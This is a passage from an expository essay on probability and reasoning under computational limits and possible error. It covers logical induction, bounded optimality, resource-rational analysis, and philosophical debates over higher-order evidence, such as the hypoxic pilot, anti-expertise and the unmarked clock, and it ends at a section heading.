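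In 1964 the philosopher Haim Gaifman formulated coherence for probabilities over the sentences of a formal language. He also proposed that a reasoner's credence in a universal claim should approach 1 as the instances she has checked approach all of them. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, no computable method can satisfy this condition and also become coherent in the limit.

Forty years later, Gaifman considered how a reasoner with limited resources could assign probabilities to arithmetical statements. In his account, her credences at any moment cover a limited set of sentences and obey the usual axioms within that set. She is required to give two sentences equal credence only if she can show, with the means she has, that they are equivalent. This suits Ian, who cannot show that "the trillionth digit is 2" is equivalent to "1 + 1 = 2". But the account assumes that all of a reasoner's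 deductions are valid, so it does not allow for one who makes a mistake and wrongly believes she has shown an equivalence.

### Logical induction

The most developed theory of unfinished computation is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In this theory, a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, while a slower process produces proofs. The probabilities serve as prices for shares in the sentences. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner with credence 0.75 in φ will buy or sell shares at 75 cents.

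The definition has three ingredients:

- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, where Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n.
- A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of growing sets D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on, where Dₙ contains the sentences proved by day n. For example, Dₙ might be every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A *trader* is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each Tₙ is a list of orders to buy and sell, whose sizes may depend on the prices so far.

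Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. A trader who buys four shares of the first and sells three of the second and one of the third pays $2.47 overall. Her holdings are worth $3 if the conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so she gains either way.

Let W be any way of assigning truth and falsity to sentences that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with everything in Dₙ, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the trader's net gain by day n if W is how things are. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

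{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

is bounded below but not above. In words, her possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while her possible gains grow without limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it whose strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Only a logically omniscient reasoner can pass the usual Dutch book test. This weaker version limits the bookmaker's computing time, and a reasoner fails it only if the bookmaker wins more than a few times.

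Under the criterion, a market's prices must reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. Some endless lists of theorems are easy to write out but have proofs that get longer very quickly. If the price of the nth theorem on day n fell below 0.99 again and again, forever, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, gain at least a cent and repeat, and her profits would have no limit. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth theorem on day n must therefore approach 1, however long the proof takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. Similarly, if late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor eventually prices "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents, which matches Ian's credence.

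Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. For any trader, one can find prices at which that trader does not want to trade. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and finds such prices for the combined trader. They consider the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, because it uses its resources inefficiently and does not select what to reason about. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor.

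### Calibration and self-trust

A reasoner is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which she gives credence 0.7 are true, and likewise for other values. Mathematical claims make this hard to guarantee. For example, sentences might come in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the sentences in each batch are all true or all false, depending on whether some unpredictable digit of π is even. The right credence for each sentence is 0.5. But after a batch of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences to which she has given credence 0.5 will be true, and after the next few batches, nearly all may be false.

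The guarantee is therefore conditional. Suppose the deductive process will eventually settle every sentence in a sequence, and a logical inductor prices some of them between 0.6 and 0.7. If the proportion of truths among those converges, it converges to a value in that range.

Self-trust concerns the reasoner's future credences. Roughly, for a later day m,

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p

so that, on the supposition that it will later give φ a credence above p, a logical inductor already gives φ a credence of at least about p. Gödel's theorems rule out strong forms of self-trust for systems that deal only in proofs. Logical inductors avoid the usual paradoxes because traders must respond continuously to prices, with no sudden switch from buying to selling. Take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Any price clearly above or below 50 cents would be a gift to traders.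 According to MIRI, the prices of such sentences move extremely close to 50 cents, and no polynomial-time method can tell on which side of it they fall.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". Jocko's drug undermines a different kind of trust. The logical inductor's guarantee concerns the later price Pₘ(φ), which is a mathematical fact about what a certain algorithm outputs. The logician doubts whether her brain, or her computer, will output what the algorithm specifies.

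### Faults in a logical inductor

Two parts of the definition exclude faults. First, the sets Dₙ only grow, so the deductive process cannot withdraw a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing it as a database of machine-checked proofs. If a slip let a falsehood into the database, traders could value shares in that falsehood at a full dollar, which would drive its price towards 1. If a correct disproof then arrived, no assignment of truth values would be consistent with the database. From that day on, traders would have no gains or losses to count, so any prices would pass the test. Second, a market must be a computable sequence, which a machine that fails at random does not produce.

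The criterion tolerates some errors in the prices, which is an exception to the suspicion about errorless algorithms. Exploitation requires unlimited gains, and a trader can make only a limited amount from finitely many bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices change arbitrarily on finitely many days. A machine that breaks down for a week and then recovers therefore still has every property the theory guarantees.

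The exception does not cover a machine with a steady error rate. Suppose a fault sets the price of "1 + 1 = 2" to 50 cents on 1% of days, forever. A trader can follow a rule of buying more shares the lower the price, which has her buy half a share at 50 cents. On each faulty day she pays 25 cents for something worth 50 cents, and on other days she loses nothing. Her gains have no limit, so the machine is not a logical inductor, however good its program is. Real reasoners keep making mistakes, so they are more like this machine than like the one that breaks down for a week.

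### The best program for a given machine

A different approach judges the program and the machine together. In 1987, Horvitz introduced the term "bounded optimality" in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* for making the best use of computation, given the problems a system can expect and the resources it has. His example is a program that advises on a patient with breathing trouble in intensive care. One method of inference gives the most valuable answer if there is time to run it, a second improves faster at first, and a stored rule gives a crude answer immediately. As the patient's condition becomes more urgent, the best choice shifts from the first method to the second, and then to the stored rule.

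Horvitz's basic definition selects the best strategy for a particular problem. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made bounded optimality a property of the whole program. If M is a machine, L_M the set of programs that it can run and E the environment it will face, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

where V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what the machine does when it runs l in that environment. The program need not work out that it is the best one, and it may be full of shortcuts. It only has to do better on average than every other program that the machine could have run.

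Nothing in this formula requires the machine to be reliable. If M sometimes fails, V can be an average over its possible faults f:

V(l, M, E) = Σ P(f | M) × V(l, M, E, f)

Suppose a machine makes errors as often as the woman with the column of figures, so that one pass through a sum is right with probability 0.82. A correct total earns $1 and each pass costs 2 cents. One program adds the column once. Another adds it three times and reports any total it gets at least twice. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three passes are right with probability 0.91.

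| Program | On a machine that never slips | On this machine |
|---|---|---|
| Add once | $0.98 | $0.80 |
| Add three times | $0.94 | $0.85 |

The second program wastes 4 cents on a perfect machine but is worth 5 cents more on the real one. Bounded optimality thus covers faulty computation directly, without requiring the machine to have beliefs about its own errors.

The definition specifies the best program, l*, but leaves out how a designer would find it. A designer who wrongly believes that the machine never makes errors will install the first program and lose about 5 cents on every sum. So will a designer who knows the fault rate but miscalculates the table, much as Icard did with the icy roads. The designer could also be treated as a machine running a program for choosing programs, but someone would have to choose that program too. In discussing what designers can expect of an agent,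 Icard writes that it does what they program it to do, "or perhaps it malfunctions", and does not pursue the point.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have used the same kind of optimization to explain human behaviour. In resource-rational analysis, they work out which procedure would serve a mind best, given the time and effort that thinking takes, and compare it with what people do. Edward Vul and colleagues (2009) considered a person who decides by sampling possible states of the world in proportion to their probability and then choosing the act that does best in those samples. More samples give better decisions but take longer. They found that under reasonable assumptions the best number of samples is often one. This would explain why people who face the same gamble repeatedly tend to spread their choices in proportion to the probabilities instead of always picking the most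 likely outcome.

Icard compared samplers in 100,000 simulated decisions, deducting a varying amount from the score for each sample. An agent that always took one sample scored 65.6 on average, one that took two or three scored 67.4, and one that took nine scored 61.1. The agent that scored highest, at 68.5, first checked the size of the deduction and then used a rule of thumb to decide how many samples to take. It did so even though Icard deducted the equivalent of an extra sample for checking. As he points out, such a comparison justifies a procedure only relative to the others tested. Vul and colleagues had not included an agent that checked the deduction first.

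These models assume that the mind draws its samples perfectly. Falk Lieder and colleagues (2012) dropped that assumption. In their model, each sample starts at an arbitrary point and changes through a series of small random adjustments, so stopping early leaves it biased towards the starting point. If the adjustments take enough time or effort, the best policy is to stop while the bias is still considerable. They suggest this as an explanation of anchoring, the bias towards a random number that Tversky and Kahneman found in people's estimates.

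Someone's estimate can be biased in this way without her making any mistake. She has followed the best available procedure and stopped at the right time, but her answer is biased because the computation is unfinished. A model of faulty computation would also have to let individual adjustments go wrong. The optimization would allow such errors, as in the adding machine example, but the best stopping point might change.

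### Deciding how long to decide

If thinking takes time or effort, a reasoner must decide whether to think, and that decision can itself take thought. Savage suspected in 1954 that any attempt to formalize this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". Five years earlier, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had raised a similar worry that if acting intelligently required first reflecting intelligently on how to act, one would also have to reflect on how to reflect, and so on without end.

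Hacking answered that the higher levels soon take so little effort that they can be ignored. A programmer may spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding whether to use a simulation that will take hours of computer time, and can sensibly ignore the ten minutes. This works for the programmer, but as Icard objects, it gives no reason to think that the effort always shrinks in this way. Horvitz hoped for a principled way to determine how much a system should reason about its reasoning, but expected that designers would often have to set a limit by experience or rule of thumb. In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman replied mathematically, modelling an agent who chooses among acts, among ways of choosing acts, and so on upwards. He found conditions under which the levels converge, so that going up another level changes nothing.

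Icard traces the paradox to three claims that cannot all be true: that one can consult decision theory in every choice, that consulting it is itself deliberation, and that it sometimes recommends not deliberating. He gives up the first claim. For example, a driver heading at full speed towards a fork in the road should not start comparing the highways, and she should not consult decision theory about whether to compare them.

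He proposes a simple monitor in place of a top level of deliberation. It runs before every step and determines only whether the agent acts or thinks further, based on a few easily noticed features such as the stakes and the time left. Because the monitor works like a reflex, the agent doesn't have to decide whether to use it. If the monitor calls for more thought, the agent can take up any question it likes, including how best to think, and the monitor then runs again. The agent can therefore go up as many levels as it needs to without first settling an endless series of questions.

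The monitor has to use little computation, and Icard thinks that a reliable one could. Suppose instead that it wrongly triggers action in 1% of its checks. An agent that needs 20 more steps of thought, with a check before each, will then act prematurely about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20). A designer who knows the error rate can include this loss in V and perhaps choose a monitor that errs towards further thought. The agent cannot compensate by deliberating more carefully, since the monitor controls whether it deliberates at all.

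## Whether doubt about one's reasoning should change one's beliefs

The logician who heard about Jocko's drug had to decide whether to keep trusting a proof. Philosophers more often discuss this kind of doubt using the example of a pilot who reaches a conclusion about fuel. Because her conclusion is an ordinary claim and not a truth of logic, her problem would remain even if nobody had to be certain of logic.

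### The hypoxia case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version of the case that draws on several philosophers, including Adam Elga and Miriam Schoenfield. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to degree 0.99. She calculates and concludes that she has enough (call this claim G), and the evidence does support G. Then she checks her altitude and realizes that she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning but leaves them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

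The gauges and maps are first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question at issue. The altitude is higher-order evidence, which concerns how well Aisha has assessed the first-order evidence. If she saw fuel leaking from a tank, she would have evidence against G. If she learned that a gauge was broken, its reading would no longer support G for anyone. The altitude neither counts against G nor undermines the gauge readings, so a colleague on the ground with the same information, including the altitude, could remain confident of G.

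Yet if Aisha reasons no better than a coin toss, the fact that she reached G tells her nothing. Half the time she would have picked the claim that the gauges support, and half the time the other, so the probability that her conclusion is true is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

### Three answers and what they cost

Philosophers have defended three answers to the question of what Aisha should believe:

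- *Lower the credence.* She should become much less confident of G, with a credence of around 0.5. Christensen and Elga defend this.
- *Dismiss the doubt.* She should stay confident of G and confident that her evidence supports it. Titelbaum's fixed-point thesis points this way, as does Smithies's account of ideal reasoners. Thomas Kelly tentatively took a similar view of disagreements between equally well-informed people.
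- *Split the levels.* She should stay confident of G while doubting that her evidence supports it. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates, Brian Weatherson, Timothy Williamson and Ralph Wedgwood have defended this option.

Dismissing the doubt looks dogmatic. If Aisha ignored the doubt about her calculation and set off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers, she would be grossly irresponsible. Kelly replies that dogmatism is not always irrational, and Richard Feldman allows that someone who stays firm can be respecting the evidence if their first assessment was correct. But a pilot who had miscalculated would feel just as entitled to stay firm.

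Level-splitting treats evidence about one's reasoning as bearing on whether that reasoning is sound, not on the claim it was used to assess. Williamson argues that someone's evidence can make a claim very probable while also making it very probable that the claim is improbable on that evidence. Feldman objects that the belief "G, but my evidence does not support G" cannot be both true and reasonable, because if the second half is true, believing the first half is unreasonable.

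Sophie Horowitz adds that level-splitting would let Aisha build a false record of success. Suppose she does ten such calculations at this altitude and keeps a credence of 0.99 in each conclusion. If the conclusions are independent, she should be about 90% confident that all ten are true (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). A pilot who did no better than chance would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). Aisha could therefore conclude, without checking any of her answers, that hypoxia had never affected her.

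Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that something is wrong with a pilot who ignores such a warning, but she attributes the fault to the pilot's dispositions. A habit of keeping one's beliefs in these circumstances will usually lead to bad results, even if this time it preserves a belief that the pilot's evidence supports. This explains why Aisha can be criticized, but it does not rule out her inference from ten unchecked answers to a perfect record.

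Lowering the credence gives the most intuitive result but is the hardest to explain. Aisha can still see the gauges, and if she may rely on them, she can argue that they support G, that she concluded G, and that hypoxia therefore hasn't affected her. To rule this out, defenders of lowering adopt a principle called Independence, under which she must not rely on a piece of reasoning when judging how reliable it is. But she then has to set aside evidence that in fact supports G.

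Kelly objects that this makes rationality too easy, since a pilot who had made a mistake in the calculation could make up for it by lowering her credence too. Christensen replies that the pilot who took every step correctly is still more rational. It is also unclear how much of her own reasoning a person should set aside, since someone with reason to doubt all of it would have none left to assess the doubt with.

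González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, denies that the person who lowers her confidence is neglecting her reasons. In his example, Jane works out that she owes Olga $55, then learns that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her arithmetic unreliable. In fact, the pill has had no effect. Her premises still entail the answer, so her reasons are as strong as before, but she can no longer competently rely on them. He holds that people should respond only to the reasons available to them, and that these reasons are no longer available to Jane. On this view, though, learning about the pill can make a reason unavailable to Jane even while her arithmetic remains perfect.

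Christensen accepts that lowering the credence can make a reasoner incoherent. *Rationality for the Self-Aware* (2021) describes a pilot, Amelia, who has a note from a reliable friend stating two facts. Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and either Kayla was born in May or both Layla and Lola were. Amelia correctly infers that Karla was not born in May unless Layla was, and then realizes that at her altitude she is probably hypoxic. She should lose confidence in her conclusion, but the altitude gives her no reason to doubt the note. She therefore ends up less confident of the conclusion than of the two facts that entail it, which is incoherent. Christensen found the same conflict of ideals in the case of Jocko's drug, and he now calls it an epistemic dilemma.

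Horowitz and Schoenfield also point out that a perfectly rational pilot who lowers her credence whenever she hears that she may have hypoxia will move away from what her evidence supports, and so will tend to be less accurate than if she had ignored the warning. Schoenfield's explanation is that the best plan to follow may differ from the best plan to make. For example, someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but is always late might do better to plan on leaving at 10.

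The difference shows up in the hypoxia case if error is measured as the square of the gap between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A pilot who always gives credence 0.99 to whichever claim her evidence supports has an average error of about 0.01. A pilot who tries to do this at Aisha's altitude picks the wrong claim half the time, for an average error of 0.49. A pilot who plans to settle on 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so hers is the better plan to make.

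This seems to be the best reason for Aisha to lower her credence, because it requires only that she care about accuracy. Horowitz objects that it would also support plans such as eating a sandwich before reasoning, and that the best plan might differ from person to person. The second point is a weak objection if the aim is to advise people who make mistakes, because different people make different mistakes.

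### Thinking oneself an anti-expert

If Aisha lowers her credence because she doubts her own judgement, it is difficult to say what she doubts. The philosopher Roy Sorensen studied an extreme form of self-doubt, in which a person thinks she is an anti-expert. Someone is an anti-expert about a claim p if either she believes p and p is false, or she does not believe p and p is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives Sorensen's argument that a consistent person who knows what she believes cannot think she is an anti-expert about p, meaning someone who believes p exactly when p is false. If she believes p, she knows that she does, so to be an anti-expert she would need p to be false, which contradicts her belief. If she does not believe p, she knows this too, so to be an anti-expert she would need p to be true. Accepting that she was an anti-expert would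 then commit her to p, which she does not believe. She can still consistently think that someone else is an anti-expert.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, extend the result to degrees of belief and to people with decent but imperfect knowledge of their own beliefs. They distinguish faculties that track the truth poorly from those that tend to produce false beliefs, and argue that the two call for very different responses. But even a mild doubt can be incoherent. An example is someone who has a credence above 0.99 in q and also thinks, "I am at least 5% likely to be badly wrong about q," where being badly wrong means having a credence above 0.99 in q when q is false, or below 0.01 when q is true.

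1. She knows her own credence, so she is certain that it is above 0.99.
2. She therefore gives no credence to the possibility that it is below 0.01. The only way left for her to be badly wrong is for q to be false.
3. Her credence that she is badly wrong must therefore equal her credence in not-q.
4. If that is at least 0.05, her credence in q is at most 0.95. But it is above 0.99.

A coherent person who knows her own credences can therefore give no more credence to being badly wrong about q than she gives to not-q. It might seem that she should lower her credence in q, and Egan and Elga recommend something like this for Professor X, a geologist who finds that Professor Z has a terrible record in geology and then discovers that she herself is Professor Z. They say that she should change her geological opinions so that she is no longer an anti-expert.

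The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves her without a reason to revise. If she thinks her present views are unreliable, she is incoherent. If she thinks only her past views were unreliable, she has no reason to change her present ones. Her remaining option is to ignore the evidence.

The entry makes a similar complaint about Egan and Elga's example of a teacher with a failing memory, who thinks that a student is named Sarah and then overhears someone calling her Kate. Suppose, for illustration, that he is ten times as likely to hear this if she is not Sarah as if she is. If his credence that she is Sarah was 0.99, it falls to 0.91, but if he had already lowered it to 0.90 because of his poor memory, it falls to 0.47. Taking account of his memory therefore makes him more responsive to other evidence, but the calculation does not show why his poor memory should have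 lowered his credence from 0.99 to 0.90.

The objection seems too strong for someone in Aisha's position. Her present credence rests on a calculation she finished a minute ago, and she can think that calculation was as likely to be wrong as right. That gives her a reason to revise now, even though she does not expect her revised credence to be unreliable. Holding the old credence alongside the doubt makes her incoherent, but only until she revises.

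Revising a belief does not help if the new belief would also be wrong. In one imagined case, a neurologist learns of a device that makes people believe that their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. If she has good evidence that the device is working on her, any opinion she forms about that state gives her a reason to abandon it. Some philosophers think that with strong enough evidence she should believe that she is an anti-expert, someone whose opinions on the subject are wrong, even if this makes her beliefs incoherent. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people can become more rational by believing that they are anti-experts.

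### Self-Respect

A doubt about one's own credence can also take a conditional form. If someone treats a weather forecaster as an expert on rain, her credence in rain, on the condition that the forecaster's credence is 0.7, will be 0.7. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, considers the corresponding attitude to one's own present credences:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

He calls this principle Self-Respect. It requires only that she not regard her own credence as too high or too low, and she need not think she is better than anyone else. Several philosophers have called it undeniable or uncontroversial, but someone who doubts her own judgement seems to violate it. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.9 that her patient has an embolism, and a colleague points out that the doctor hasn't slept for 36 hours. If she now thinks 0.9 is too high, her credence in an embolism, conditional on her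 credence being 0.9, is below 0.9.

If the doctor is coherent and knows her own credences perfectly, she cannot be in this state. She is already certain that her credence in an embolism is 0.9, so conditioning on that fact leaves her credence at 0.9.

Christensen denies that rationality requires such certainty about one's own credences, just as he denies that a perfect reasoner may be certain that she never errs. Without that assumption, Self-Respect has counterexamples. Suppose reputable psychologists tell him that he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah, as many people secretly do. He should give their view some weight. But far fewer than one in 10,000 of the people with that credence are the Messiah, so his credence that he is the Messiah, given that he has a credence of about 0.0001, should be below 0.000001.

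In that example he is fairly sure that he does not have the credence he distrusts. He has less freedom when he is fairly sure that he does. Suppose that he thinks himself too optimistic about the weather, so that on the condition that his credence in sunshine tomorrow is 0.8, his credence in sunshine is 0.6. He is 90% confident that his credence is 0.8, and he is right. If y is his credence in sunshine on the condition that it is not 0.8, coherence requires

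P(sunshine) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × y

Since y lies between 0 and 1, the result must lie between 0.54 and 0.64. His actual credence is 0.8, so he is incoherent.

Christensen concludes that the more confident and accurate people are about their own credences, the closer they must come to Self-Respect. He does not think this gives anyone special authority over her own beliefs. If his wife also has a credence of 0.8 in sunshine, and he is rightly confident that she does, he cannot coherently keep his own 0.8 while thinking that hers indicates a probability of 0.6. Whether the credence is his or his wife's, the mistake is to ignore something he takes to be evidence about the weather.

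He cannot easily correct the mistake by conditionalizing. If he conditionalizes on "my credence in sunshine is 0.8", his credence in sunshine drops to 0.6, and he becomes certain that it is 0.8 just as that stops being true. He can avoid this by conditionalizing on what his credence was at noon, but then he is treating his earlier self much as he would treat his wife.

### Deferring to the rational credence

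Another approach compares a person's credence with the one that would be rational for her. Let R be the credences that a perfectly rational person would have in her situation, with the same evidence. The principle of Rational Reflection is

P(q | R(q) = x) = x

This lets a person doubt herself coherently, because P and R are different sets of credences. The doctor can know that her credence is 0.9 and think that a rational doctor's would be lower. The principle also gives the intuitive answer for Aisha. If she thinks it equally likely that the rational credence in G is 0.99 or 0.01, her own should be the average, 0.5.

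Christensen and Elga argued against Rational Reflection using a case that Williamson introduced. Chloe is looking at an unmarked clock whose only hand, a minute hand, jumps from one minute to the next. The hand points to 20 minutes past the hour, but she cannot see its position precisely enough to be sure. The three philosophers agree that she should be most confident of the true position and less confident of positions further away, and that she can work this out herself.

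Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the rational credences are 0.5 for the true position and 0.25 for the minute on each side. Chloe should then have credence 0.25 in 19, 0.5 in 20 and 0.25 in 21. But she can reason as follows about how confident she ought to be that the hand is at 20:

| If the hand is at | Her credence in this | Rational credence in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
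| 21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Her best estimate of the rational credence in 20 is the weighted average of the last column, 0.375. Her own credence is 0.5, so she must think it may be too high but cannot be too low. She violates Rational Reflection even though her credences are as they should be. Rational Reflection requires her credence in 20 to be 0.5 on the condition that 0.5 is the rational credence. But 0.5 is rational only if the hand is at 20, so on that condition she can be certain that it is there.

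In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013), Elga revises the principle. He argues that a perfectly rational person may be unsure that she is rational, so someone who supposes that R is the ideal set of credences knows something that R leaves open. She should defer to what R would be with that information added:

P(q | R is ideal) = R(q | R is ideal)

Chloe satisfies Elga's revised principle. If she supposes that the credences suited to a hand at 20 are ideal, she becomes certain that the hand is at 20, and so would anyone with those credences who made the same supposition. She may still think that her credence is probably higher than is rational. The revision therefore allows some level-splitting, but only where people can predict that what is rational to believe will differ from what is true.

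Other philosophers reject the case. Robert Stalnaker and Smithies deny that anyone can be rationally uncertain about her evidence or what it supports in the way that Chloe is. In *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, McCutcheon (2018) argues that Christensen and Elga neglect the difference between random and systematic error, which matters because ideal agents are subject only to random error. Lasonen-Aarnio, by contrast, thinks even Elga's principle presupposes too much self-knowledge. Christensen objects that the principle requires people to defer a little to every theory of rationality they think might be right, including theories on which rational belief does not aim at truth.

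### Doubting the rule itself

Lasonen-Aarnio also has a more general objection to lowering one's credence in cases like Aisha's. Before Aisha noticed her altitude, she was following a good rule, which was roughly to believe what her evidence supports. If evidence about her altitude can override that rule, it is natural to add an exception for evidence of hypoxia. But she could also get evidence that she is bad at applying the rule with the exception. Ranking the rules does not help, because she could doubt the higher rules and the ranking too. A single master rule that gave the right response to every possible situation would be too complicated for anyone to grasp. And if no evidence could override the master rule, Lasonen-Aarnio asks why we shouldn't say the same of the simple rule that Aisha began with.

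A related objection is that a policy of yielding to doubt can undermine itself. Christensen gives the example of Connie, a student who accepts Internalism, a theory of what justifies beliefs. She also accepts Conciliationism, the view that people should move towards the opinions of those who are at least as likely to be right. Connie learns from a (fictional) survey that most epistemologists reject Internalism, so she lowers her credence in it. She then reads that most of them also reject Conciliationism and think that a rational person relies on her own assessment of the arguments. Following Conciliationism, she comes to think that they are probably right. But if they are, she should not have let them change her mind about Internalism. Conciliationism thus appears to require her both to lower her credence in Internalism and to raise it again.

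Elga concluded in 2010 that principles like Conciliationism must not apply to doubts about themselves. He drew on an argument by David Lewis and Hartry Field that a person's most fundamental methods of forming beliefs must recommend their own use. This exemption breaks the loop, but it lets Connie disregard experts on Conciliationism when she may not disregard experts on any other subject.

Christensen says that Connie should keep her low credence in Internalism even though she now thinks that credence is irrational. Conciliationism requires the low credence, but it does not require her to adopt the beliefs she comes to regard as rational. She therefore splits the levels, which Christensen thinks can be rational.

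His main example, adapted from Zach Barnett, is Dara, a college student whose professors all teach that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They agree that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate, but deny that such beliefs are rational. Dara reasonably believes them, given their expertise and arguments. He also believes that the sandwich he has packed will nourish rather than poison him, because his earlier sandwiches nourished him. He should keep believing this while thinking the belief irrational, since on his professors' theory its irrationality does not make it less likely to be true.

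Christensen contrasts Dara with Sam, a detective who works late and concludes that Lucy is a jewel thief. His partner tells him that he nearly always misreads forensic evidence when he works late. Sam cannot stay confident that Lucy is guilty, because his tiredness probably made him inaccurate as well as irrational. Aisha is like Sam, while Connie is more like Dara because she thinks deferring to the experts is irrational but likely to lead her to the truth.

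Christensen's reply to the loop is more convincing than Elga's, but it does not fully answer Lasonen-Aarnio. If Connie must keep conciliating however much she doubts Conciliationism, then there is at least one rule that doubt cannot override. Defenders of lowering confidence need to explain why doubt cannot override this rule but can override the simple rule of believing what the evidence supports. Schoenfield's distinction between plans suggests an answer. Pilots who try to follow the simple rule at high altitude do worse than pilots who heed the warning.

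### Treating one's reasoning as an instrument

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (Schoenfield, 2025) describes a pilot flying from London to Philadelphia whose employer asks whether she can reach Los Angeles instead. Her credence that she can (L) is 0.5. She reads her instruments (E), works out that E supports L, and becomes confident of L. Ground control then tells her that she has been hypoxic for several minutes and that pilots in this condition do no better than chance. Schoenfield asks whether conditionalization can explain why the pilot should now lower her credence in L. The earlier proof that conditionalization never lowers a certainty does not settle this, because the pilot is not certain of L.

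Before take-off, an ideal Bayesian already had a high credence in L given E. She also knew that the state of her brain in flight would not affect how far the plane could fly. Her credence in L given both E and the news about hypoxia was therefore just as high, so by conditionalization her credence in L should stay high when ground control gives her that news.

Conditionalization works much better for doubts about eyesight. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that the wall in the next room is red. She goes in and the wall looks red, so her credence rises. She then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance, and her credence returns to 0.5. She has treated her eyes as an instrument, updating on how the wall looks and discounting that evidence once she learns the instrument is faulty. The pilot could try to treat her reasoning the same way. She would start with a credence of 0.5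 that E supports L, raise it when she notices that she has judged that it does, and return to 0.5 when she learns of the hypoxia.

Schoenfield shows that this fails if the judgement is about what it is rational to believe. Suppose the pilot should begin with a credence of 0.5 that E supports L. By a principle like Elga's, her credence in L given E alone should then also be 0.5. But then E alone does not support L, and a pilot who has followed this argument will know that. So she can hardly judge that E supports L, or have a credence of 0.5 that it does.

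Schoenfield's own proposal distinguishes a person's *instantaneous* credences, which show in what she would say or do at once, from her *reflective* credences, which she would reach after careful thought. On this proposal, the pilot is uncertain about her reflective credences rather than about rationality. Before take-off, her reflective credence in L given E is high, but her instantaneous one is 0.5 because she has not yet thought about it. When she works it out, she learns her reflective credence and defers to it. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops trusting the thinking she does on the plane, and her instantaneous credence returns to 0.5.

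The pilot's instantaneous credences can change by conditionalization throughout, but her reflective credences cannot. Schoenfield compares reflective credences to "paper credences", the opinions that someone would have after reading every piece of paper within reach. If a newspaper on the table predicts rain, someone sitting at the table has a high paper credence in rain even if she never opens the newspaper. If it is moved out of her reach, her paper credence changes, although she has learned nothing. Hypoxia likewise puts the results of clear-headed reasoning out of the pilot's reach.

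Schoenfield presents this as a sketch of what she herself does when she gives up a belief in response to such news. It does not support Christensen and others' claim that even an ideal reasoner should lower her credence. An ideal Bayesian would have done all her thinking before take-off, so her instantaneous and reflective credences would never differ.

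## How far to correct a belief for one's own reliability

Someone who accepts that doubt about her reasoning should change her confidence still has to work out by how much. One approach is to correct her credences as she would correct the readings of an instrument. A nurse who knows that a thermometer reads half a degree high subtracts half a degree, and a reasoner who knows how often her conclusions turn out to be true can make a similar adjustment. Philosophers have proposed three rules for this. One starts from her conclusion, another from what her evidence really supports, and the third from how confident she was.

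The differences show up in a case from Sliwa and Horowitz's *Respecting All The Evidence*. Anton, an anaesthetist, must choose between doses A and B of a painkiller. The medical evidence, assessed correctly, settles which dose is right. Anton reasons correctly and becomes highly confident of B. His colleague Ana misjudges the same evidence and becomes highly confident of A. Sam, the hospital's chef, then tells them both that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in their food, and that doctors in their condition choose the right dose only 60% of the time. Sam actually used ordinary porcini, but neither doctor has reason to suspect this.

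### Starting from the conclusion

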